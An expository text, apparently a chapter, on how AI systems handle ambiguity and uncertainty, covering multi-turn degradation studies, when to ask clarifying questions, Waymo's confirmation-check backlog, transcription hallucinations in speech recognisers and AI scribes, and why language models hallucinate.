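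In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that sensors cannot capture all the relevant context. In their example, a caller asks to be connected to someone who is dictating a document in a building that can locate her. Whether the call should go through may depend on her mood, her relationship with the caller, and whether the document is her resignation letter. Even for a thermostat, the temperature alone doesn't determine whether a room is too hot, because the owner may have just come back from a jog.

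Asking users to keep the system informed doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because, as Bellotti and Edwards noted, users are very poor at remembering to update such settings. They concluded that a device should show what it has inferred, how, and what it is doing as a result, so that the user can overrule it.

Inference keeps improving, which reduces the ambiguity. A watch can now detect the jog, and a thermostat could learn that its owner turns the heating down afterwards. Bellotti and Edwards accepted that inference is sometimes useful. But it works only where the hidden fact affects something the system can detect, and it works best for people with regular habits. If the owner turns the heating down after eight runs out of ten, a thermostat that does so every time will be wrong after the other two. If the woman at her desk hasn't decided whether she wants to take the call, the system has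 no preference to infer yet.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often give language models context a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects the answers. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that together held the same information. One was an arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs while some of them melt. In the split version, the first message asked only how long he would take to get ready, and later messages gave his speed, his target and the rate of melting.

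Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The tasks were solving arithmetic problems and writing Python code, database queries, software commands, table captions and summaries. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the researchers split the instruction across several messages, and scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1, one of the two strongest models in the test, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. The rewording explains little of the drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces were in one message as a bulleted list.

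Laban and colleagues then separated what a model can do on a good run from how much its runs differ. For each instruction they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as a measure of aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as a measure of unreliability:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by only 16% but increased unreliability by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad one on the same task was about 50 points, so a user could get a good answer one day and a useless one the next from the same facts.

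Turning down the software's randomness hardly helped when instructions were split. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but on split instructions it was still about 32.

By the last message, the model has all the information it needs to resolve the ambiguity, but its earlier guesses still affect its answers. The models tended to offer a complete answer too soon, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the real details. The two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest, possibly because their responses were 33% longer on average and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

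Real people don't give one fact per message, which is a fair objection to the test. Laban and colleagues checked whether this mattered by splitting 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces, and the two models they tested became unreliable with only two pieces. In other ways the test was lenient. The simulated user always supplied enough information in the end and, according to the conference version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a model could make an attempt after every message and received credit for its best one. The 39% figure therefore probably doesn't exaggerate the models' weakness, but it doesn't measure how often real users get bad answers.

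Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) blamed a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend, and denied that the models lack the necessary ability. Laban and colleagues had also found that ability on a good run fell only modestly, so the two accounts partly agree.

Training can apparently remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to instructions given in pieces as they did to the same instructions given all at once. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions.

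Newer models have improved only a little without such training. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

Letting the model retrieve documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions whose answers combine several facts. Performance still fell with retrieval, and the retrieval method that did best on complete questions had the largest drop.

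Medical conversations show a similar fall. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their next questions. This is weaker evidence about ambiguity, since a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

Users can recover some of the loss by restating their requests. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it had the complete instruction from the start. The old wrong answers were still in the conversation, which is a reason to follow the researchers' advice to ask the model for a summary of the requests and start a new chat with that summary.

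### Which piece do you mean?

Laban's test eventually supplies all the missing information, so it can't show whether a model notices an ambiguity when it arises. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied that with a puzzle. A human helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI worker which pieces to place. The worker sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. The helper may think "the pink spiral piece" is precise even though the worker has two of them.

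On 554 recorded placements, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned internally to its choices averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately to spread its confidence over all the pieces, the average for the chosen piece was 55%, much closer to its accuracy. These stated probabilities still separated right choices from wrong ones only weakly. Given one of each, the right choice had the higher confidence about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

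As the researchers rewrote instructions from very specific to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy of the stated probabilities rose from about 1.9 to 4.0 bits. For comparison, 24 equally likely pieces would give 4.6 bits. Adding look-alike pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the entropy.

Poelitz and colleagues worked out why by comparing the same turns with and without the look-alikes. When the worker was given images of the board, its first choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a piece in the look-alike group. The worker's confidence had moved almost intact from one piece to another, when it should have been divided between them. Any safeguard that relies on the model's own uncertainty will therefore miss many cases where two things are easily confused.

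The models also rarely asked which piece the helper meant. With images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5, the newest, on 6.2%. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well aimed, since it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the worker in the original recording had chosen wrongly and on 11.1% of those where the worker had chosen correctly.

In a further experiment, 210 adults in the United Kingdom judged recorded moves from the helper's point of view. Each saw one version of the worker's messages:

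| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubt added to some wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubt added when the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

Participants couldn't tell correct moves from incorrect ones at all with the original messages, which often just repeated the helper's own words. No one could deploy the best-worded version, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. When the researchers used the model's entropy instead, participants rejected many more correct moves. Participants were also judging recordings, and they might have been more or less careful in a live puzzle.

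The precise description is the easiest improvement in the table to make, and it doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty. The health assistant could give one by replying, "So you took two tablets this morning." A patient who meant two readings could then correct it. If it replied only "Thanks, I've noted that," she wouldn't know it had misunderstood her.

### When to ask

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the patient meant two readings and a 40% chance that she meant two tablets. Suppose also that a wrong guess does 10 units of harm, and asking a question that settles the matter does 1. If the assistant assumes the more likely meaning, it will be wrong 40% of the time and do 4 units of harm on average, so asking is better.

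More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier meaning, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking. The system should ask when

$$c < (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With these penalties, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure which meaning is intended. If the penalty for a mistake is only 2, it should ask only when it is less than 50% sure, which never happens with two possible meanings because the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%. If both meanings lead to the same advice, a wrong guess does no harm and the assistant has no reason to ask.

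The two possible mistakes often differ in severity. Suppose treating tablets as readings has a penalty of 10, because the patient may take another dose too soon, while treating readings as tablets has a penalty of 2, because she delays a dose for no reason. Assuming readings then has an average penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while assuming tablets has an average penalty of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Assuming tablets is therefore the better guess, even though it is the less likely meaning. Asking which meaning is intended, with a penalty of 1, is still slightly better.

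Asking a question doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. If the patient gives a useful answer with probability $q$ and otherwise adds no information, asking is worthwhile when $c < q(1-p)L$. In the original example, this requires $q$ to be above one quarter.

With all this in favour of asking, it may seem that a careful system should always ask. But suppose that 90 of every 100 messages are 98% clear and the other 10 are split 60/40. Using the original costs, the totals are:

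| Policy | Cost on 90 clear messages | Cost on 10 ambiguous messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Always ask | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ask only about the ambiguous ones | 18 | 10 | 28 |

Always asking is the worst of the three options, and it gets worse once the patient tires of the questions and starts answering carelessly. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which messages are ambiguous.

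Current models do this part badly. GPT-4.1's internal probabilities in the puzzle typically show 97% confidence, so a system using them would put the average penalty for guessing at 0.3. With 53% accuracy, the true average is 4.7, so the system would follow the rule correctly and still fail to ask. The stated probabilities are better on average but hard to use for individual cases. Across the three models, Poelitz and colleagues calculated that expressing doubt whenever entropy was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

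### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

The rule above treats the burden of asking a question as fixed, but it wasn't fixed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car needs to know more about a junction than whether its signal is dark. During this power cut, for instance, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions.

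Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car may request a "confirmation check" from a human before crossing at a dark traffic signal. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. Its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but many requests came at once and created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

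Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) described taxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

More figures came out at a city hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 taxis, so some taxis stopped more than once. City officials counted only stops of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve taxis manually at least 63 times and that the disruption delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

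A sensible precaution could lead to this because requests form a queue. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 assistants take two minutes over each request, and so answer 35 a minute between them. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 40 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will block its junction for nearly nine minutes. Each request may be reasonable on its own, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once, and each adds to the delay for the others.

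Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That seems right about the staffing, but the software determined when to request a check, so the operational and software problems are hard to separate. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

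Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively". Like the calendar entry in the office example, this information helps to settle an ambiguous reading. One dark signal could have several explanations, but a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power can interpret the signal more confidently and send fewer requests. Some requests will remain, because the data doesn't show whether an officer is standing in a particular junction. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had set up a system for prioritising problems, but it declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car.

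### When competent people disagree

Asking people to resolve an ambiguity works only if someone knows the answer. Bellotti and Edwards described a household in which one occupant keeps turning the heating up and another keeps turning it down. Each knows what temperature they find comfortable, but the thermostat could ask them both and still not find a setting that is right for the household.

Training data contain many cases with more than one reading. Suppose five doctors review a patient's file, and three label it "see a doctor today" while two label it "wait". Developers often keep only the majority label. The doctors' votes have an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the single label has an entropy of zero, so the model is trained as if all five doctors had agreed. Keeping the vote shares, 0.6 and 0.4, would preserve the disagreement.

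Disagreement also limits how well any system can score. If doctors are unanimous on 80% of cases and split 60/40 on the rest, a system that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen doctor 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of the time. No system can do better on average without knowing which doctor will mark it, so money spent trying to remove the remaining 8% is wasted.

Before accepting a split as genuine, the developer can check for carelessness by giving the doctors the same files again a month later, without their earlier answers. A doctor who contradicts her earlier label may have been careless or may find the case a close call. If the doctors all repeat their earlier answers, they probably have different standards. Discussion might settle some of these cases, such as those where one doctor noticed something in the file that the others missed.

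For the remaining cases, the assistant's makers have to choose a policy, such as sending every disputed case to a doctor. That choice depends on how many unnecessary appointments they would accept to avoid one missed illness, which they can't learn by having a sixth doctor label the cases.

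## What is lost or invented when data are transformed?

Even when the patient's meaning is clear and her doctors agree, the model never receives exactly what she said or what the oximeter measured, because the data first go through several steps she doesn't see. Her phone compresses the sound of her voice, and a speech recogniser turns it into text. Other software averages the oximeter's readings over each minute, rounds the result and fills any gaps. A search program may pick a few passages from her medical record, and a summary may replace her earlier conversations with the assistant. Finally, another program splits the text into short pieces for the model.

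Transforming data can do harm in three ways. It can lose detail, as when software rounds 92.4 to 92. It can invent content, as when a transcript contains a sentence nobody spoke. It can also hide the fact that a value is a guess, as when the model can't distinguish a filled-in reading from a measured one.

### Detail lost

Processing an input can't add to what it reveals about the outcome. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the original input and $T$ the transformed input. If the transformation uses nothing related to $Y$ except $X$, then:

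$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X), \qquad \text{where } I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the input reduces the entropy of the outcome.

Suppose oximeter readings of 91, 92, 93 and 94 are equally common, and 80%, 40%, 20% and 0% of patients with those respective readings need a doctor. Overall, 35% need one, which gives an entropy of 0.93 bits. Knowing the exact reading reduces the entropy to 0.60 bits on average, so the reading carries 0.33 bits of information about whether a patient needs a doctor. If the software reports only "low" for 91 and 92 and "normal" for 93 and 94, 60% of patients labelled "low" and 10% of those labelled "normal" need a doctor, and the label carries only 0.21 bits. No later model can recover the other 0.12 bits from the label.

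A transformation loses nothing if someone could reverse it, as with converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, or if the details it drops have no bearing on the outcome. The inequality doesn't apply when a step brings in new evidence. For example, correcting a reading for the patient's skin tone can add information, because the reading alone doesn't include skin tone.

Engineers still transform data because the inequality limits how much information an input holds, not how easily a model can use it. A model that receives the clock times of a patient's last dose and her latest reading has to learn to subtract one from the other before learning how the drug affects her. Giving it "hours since last dose" removes that step. This can matter a lot when there are only a few hundred patients to train on, though it would hardly matter with unlimited data.

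Averaging is a common way to lose detail. If an oximeter shows 97% for 52 seconds and 85% for the other eight, the average for the minute is 95.4%, which is above the 94% threshold in the English home scheme. The dip might mean disturbed breathing or only a loose clip, but someone who sees only the average has no reason to check. Pang and colleagues proposed a classification in which a wind speed averaged over time comes with the length of the period and the range of readings within it. The assistant's software could similarly send "95.4, range 85 to 97".

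Rounding usually matters less. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. If the readings already have a standard deviation of 2 points, rounding raises it to about 2.02. It matters mainly for readings close to a threshold.

Photographs lose detail when software shrinks them to a size the model accepts. For example, software might reduce a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 by averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels into one. If the picture shows a label that says "2.5 mg", a black decimal point two pixels wide and two high would darken one pixel of the smaller picture by a quarter if it fell within a single block. If it fell across the corners of four blocks, it would darken four pixels by only a sixteenth each, and the model might well read "25 mg". Cropping the picture to the label before shrinking it would avoid this.

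Tokenisation splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or groups of digits) and gives each token an identification number. This is usually reversible, but it can obscure the structure of the text. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, 1200 becomes "120" and "0", while 12000 becomes "120" and "00". The two numbers start with the same token although one is ten times the other. Some tokenisers also convert everything to lower case, which destroys information because "US" and "us" become identical.

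Tokenisation may be one reason language models make mistakes with numbers, though probably not the only one. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from tables, cites studies in which models became less accurate when calculating directly from the data, particularly as the input grew. Most of the surveyed systems therefore leave precise calculation to ordinary code.

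Retrieval can discard far more than any of these steps. An assistant might search a 60-page medical record and pass on only the five passages most similar to the question. If one passage lists the patient's medicines and an instruction to stop one of them appears two pages later, a question about her medicines may retrieve the list without the instruction. Gomm and colleagues found a related weakness in table retrieval methods, which mostly index each table, column or row separately and ignore the relationships between tables. Sending all 60 pages would avoid the loss, but the model might then overlook the instruction in the rest of the text.

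### Words nobody spoke

A speech recogniser can add whole sentences to a transcript. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For about 1.4% of the recordings, Whisper transcribed phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a link to a website.

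The researchers found invented text by having Whisper transcribe each recording twice and comparing the transcripts. One speaker said only to pick the bread and peanut butter. Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash the second time. This method misses any invention that is the same in both transcripts, so 1.4% is probably an undercount.

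Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), and longer pauses made them more likely. They might therefore also be more likely for a breathless patient who pauses between phrases.

Those rates are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They also ran the same 187 through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show where the other services fail.

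Later work found the problem in other companies' recognisers. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Each model invented text in 21% to 44% of the 3,611 recordings. The researchers chose recordings on which the models disagreed, so these are not everyday rates. Most inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". But for six of the seven models, more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the meaning, according to a language model that graded them.

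Sound quality greatly affects how often speech models invent text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two language models that take speech as input. They rarely invented text on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, but did so in up to 20% of cases on CALLHOME, a set of noisier telephone conversations.

Recordings without speech are the hardest test, because any text the model produces is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a result from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured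 86.9% for the same model on their own test set. The rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose and how long the sounds last.

Several groups have reduced these inventions substantially. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate of 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, trained a recogniser to take the uncertainty of the sound into account. The recogniser wrote text for 4.5% of noise recordings, compared with 25% to 36% for four other recent models, although its developers assembled the test themselves.

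An improved recogniser helps only the products that adopt it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, so its faults can spread to them. The faults don't always spread in full. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

### Clinical notes

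AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, so they both transcribe and summarise. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, then that model and one from another company each tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. An independent clinician checked 12 of the surviving errors and agreed that all 12 were errors.

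Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note described the patient's rash. In another consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. All the words of the retracted plan were in the conversation, so a check that only matches phrases could miss this kind of error.

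The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. Fox and colleagues gave a reviewing model a sample of the same possible errors with strict and then lenient instructions, and the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The unit of counting also matters. They cite a study, by researchers affiliated with a vendor, in which doctors found invented content in only 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If these errors occurred independently, a note of 25 sentences would have a 31% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.9853^{25}$).

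Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's comparison, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. The case against AI scribes is therefore weaker than it would seem from their error rate alone, although a busy doctor may check a note less carefully than she would write one.

Ontario approved 20 AI scribe vendors after testing their systems on the same two simulated consultations. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reported that nine systems invented information, such as a finding of "no masses", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Two recordings are too few to estimate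 an error rate, but the test probably didn't make the systems look worse than they are, because the vendors produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, with no minimum accuracy score.

### Doubt erased

Suppose 100 patients should have logged their oxygen levels but 20 did not, and software fills the gaps with the average of the other 80. Filling in missing values is called imputation. If the 80 real readings have a variance of 8, the completed set has a variance of 6.4, a fifth less, because the 20 added values all equal the average.

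The average also looks more certain than it is. Its standard error, which measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the true one, appears to be $\sqrt{6.4/100}$ = 0.25 points. Calculated from only the 80 real readings, it is $\sqrt{8/80}$ = 0.32 points.

Multiple imputation preserves the doubt. The software fills each gap several times with different plausible values, which produces several completed datasets. The analyst repeats the calculation on each of the $m$ datasets and combines the results:

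$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$W$ is the average squared standard error within the datasets, $B$ is the variance between their estimates, and $T$ is the squared standard error of the combined estimate. If five datasets give averages of 93.8, 93.9, 94.0, 94.1 and 94.2, $B$ is 0.025 (dividing by four instead of five, as is usual for small samples). If $W$ is 0.08, $T$ is 0.11 and the standard error is 0.33, close to what the real readings justify.

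Multiple imputation doesn't reveal what the missing readings were. If patients skipped a reading because they felt too ill, values imputed from other patients' readings will be too healthy. The method will then give a wrong average with a more realistic uncertainty interval, though even that interval may not contain the true average.

Transcription often discards uncertainty in the same way. Suppose the recogniser gives a probability of 0.7 to "I've had no chest pain" and 0.3 to "I've had chest pain", but passes on only the more likely version. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero, although nobody has learned anything. If the penalty is 10 for a misunderstanding and 1 for asking a question, the assistant should ask, because the average penalty for guessing is 3. It doesn't ask, because the transcript doesn't show that there was a second version.

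Summaries can do this repeatedly. An agent, a language model that works through many steps, may produce more text than the model can take in at once. Its software then replaces the older steps with a model-written summary. If the agent noted at step 3 that a dose was "probably 15 mg, but the audio was unclear", the summary may include only "15 mg". By step 40, nothing in the agent's input shows that the recording needs checking. The retracted treatment that Fox and colleagues found is an example of a summary keeping a statement but dropping its qualification, though it involved clinical notes rather than an agent's work log. Following the advice to restart a confused chat from a summary carries the same risk, so the user should read the summary first.

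Systems that analyse tables rarely report how uncertain their results are. Gomm and colleagues reviewed 58 of these systems and found that none gave users a systematic measure of uncertainty. A system asked for the average income in Paris may have to choose between the city, its metropolitan area and the surrounding region, convert text to numbers and drop incomplete rows. It can still return a single figure with no warning. Many systems check for errors, but they mainly look for code that crashes, so they can miss code that runs without error on the wrong table.

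Some of these systems run the whole analysis several times and return only the most common answer. The user sees the same output whether three out of five runs agree or all five do. Reporting the level of agreement would take almost no extra work and would give users a rough measure of uncertainty, though all the runs may share the same mistake.

### Keeping what the processing removes

Keeping the original data lets people check a transformation later. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested how well language models detect invented text in transcripts, using a score that combines the share of inventions found with the share of detections that were correct. The best score was 58.7% when the models could compare each transcript with a correct one, and 32.8% when they could not. To produce a correct transcript, someone has to listen to the recording, which is impossible if the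 software has deleted it.

However, storing recordings creates a privacy risk. The Ontario audit described a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at a 2024 meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A compromise would be to delete recordings once the patient or doctor has checked the text, but this works only if someone checks. Ontario doctors were supposed to review the notes under the guidelines, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had.

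The auditors pointed to England as a better example because the National Health Service had told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

A record of each change lets someone find the step that went wrong. For a table, the record could list the source files, the rows the software dropped and the code it ran. Gomm and colleagues cited evidence that people without programming skills can find errors when they see a plain description of each step next to sample data. They also warned that too much detail overwhelms users, so a short summary with the full record available is probably best. The record is most useful when ordinary code processed the data, because if a model went straight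 from the table to the answer, there is no calculation to inspect.

Passing on alternatives means sending the next program several possible transcripts with their probabilities, or marking which values were filled in. This works best for mishearings, because the correct words are likely to be among the alternatives. It will probably help less with invented sentences, which often read as naturally as real ones. Barański and colleagues tried to identify inventions by how predictable a transcript's wording was. Given one transcript with an invention and one without, they picked the right one at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

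Finally, developers should process data in the same way during training and use. If the training software replaced a missing pulse with 72 and the finished app replaces it with 0, the model will treat a missing reading as a stopped heart. A subtler mismatch occurs when a model is trained on careful human transcripts but then receives a speech recogniser's output, because it hasn't learned that a "no" may be missing. Gruber and colleagues urged particular care with confidence estimates whenever data are produced differently in training and use. Consistent processing doesn't restore lost detail, but it lets the model learn how much to rely on what remains.

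## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

Even if the oximeter reading is exact, the patient's meaning is clear and the transcript is right, the assistant's advice can be wrong because the model may have learned little about patients like her. It will usually give advice anyway, in the same confident prose it uses for everything else.

### Gaps in what a model has learned

The simplest gap is a shortage of examples. If the training data include 400 patients with chronic lung disease and a reading of 91, and 300 of them didn't need a doctor, the model can learn that 75% of such patients are fine, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the data include only four such patients, three of whom were fine, the estimate is still 75%, but its standard error is about 22 points, and the model could answer "You are probably fine" in either case.

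Language models have many gaps of this kind because many facts appear only once or twice in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Other gaps appear over time. If a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a medicine after the training data was collected, the model will keep giving the old dose, no matter how many pages in that data supported it. The people the model is used for can also change, as when a family uses an assistant for a child, though it was trained on data about adults.

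More training data can't fix every error, because some come from the limits of the model itself. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't do better than chance at choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". DeepSeek-V3 had a comparable weakness in counting letters. In ten trials it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek-V3's error probably came more from the model than from its training data.

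Training text also contains falsehoods. A model that has learned a popular myth may give it a high probability, leaving no uncertainty for later steps to detect.

### Why fluent text hides the gap

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, sometimes at random, and the process repeats. Once the text reads "Her birthday is", nearly every plausible continuation is a date. If the model has learned nothing about the woman, it might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives an entropy of 8.5 bits. The software still prints one date, and the sentence looks the same as it would if that date had a probability of 0.99.

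A model is also unlikely to stop partway through an answer it cannot support. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, pointed out that people seldom break off their writing to admit that they have no idea, so a model trained on that writing gives such endings a low probability. They also noted that trigram models mostly produced gibberish, which nobody would mistake for a fact. As models' writing improved, gaps in their knowledge became harder to notice.

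### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and Vempala proved that some models must hallucinate at a certain rate even if every sentence in their training data is true.

The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the sense that they write each type of statement about as often as it occurs in the text they learned from. If one type makes up 5% of that text, it should make up about 5% of the model's output. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models towards matching the text in this way because it rewards accurate prediction. If a model gave too little probability to a whole group of statements, raising the group's probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise it.

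The proof needs an estimate of how many facts the training data missed. Suppose a collection of 10,000 mentions of birthdays includes 2,000 people whose birthday appears only once. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only mention of that person's birthday, in which case the remaining collection doesn't contain the fact. The next mention collected should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't already in the collection. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, and Alan Turing devised it.

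About 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model states must therefore be ones that do not appear in its training data. The model has no data showing which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so almost all of them will be false.

In its simplest form, the theorem holds with at least 99% probability over possible sets of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

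$M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for facts such as citations, where plausible fakes vastly outnumber real papers. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes the bound useless.

Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays and allows questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of facts appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.9% for a billion. The minimum rises toward 20% because chance variation matters less in a larger sample, but the true error rate doesn't necessarily rise with more data.

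### What the theorem doesn't show

The 2023 paper's result is narrower than its title suggests. The proof assumes that the world doesn't change, that documents are independent samples containing at most one relevant fact each, and that nobody prompts the model. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the facts a model has seen give no clue about those it hasn't. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions mostly to show that hallucination can arise even in an ideal setting, but they acknowledged that some features of real text might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

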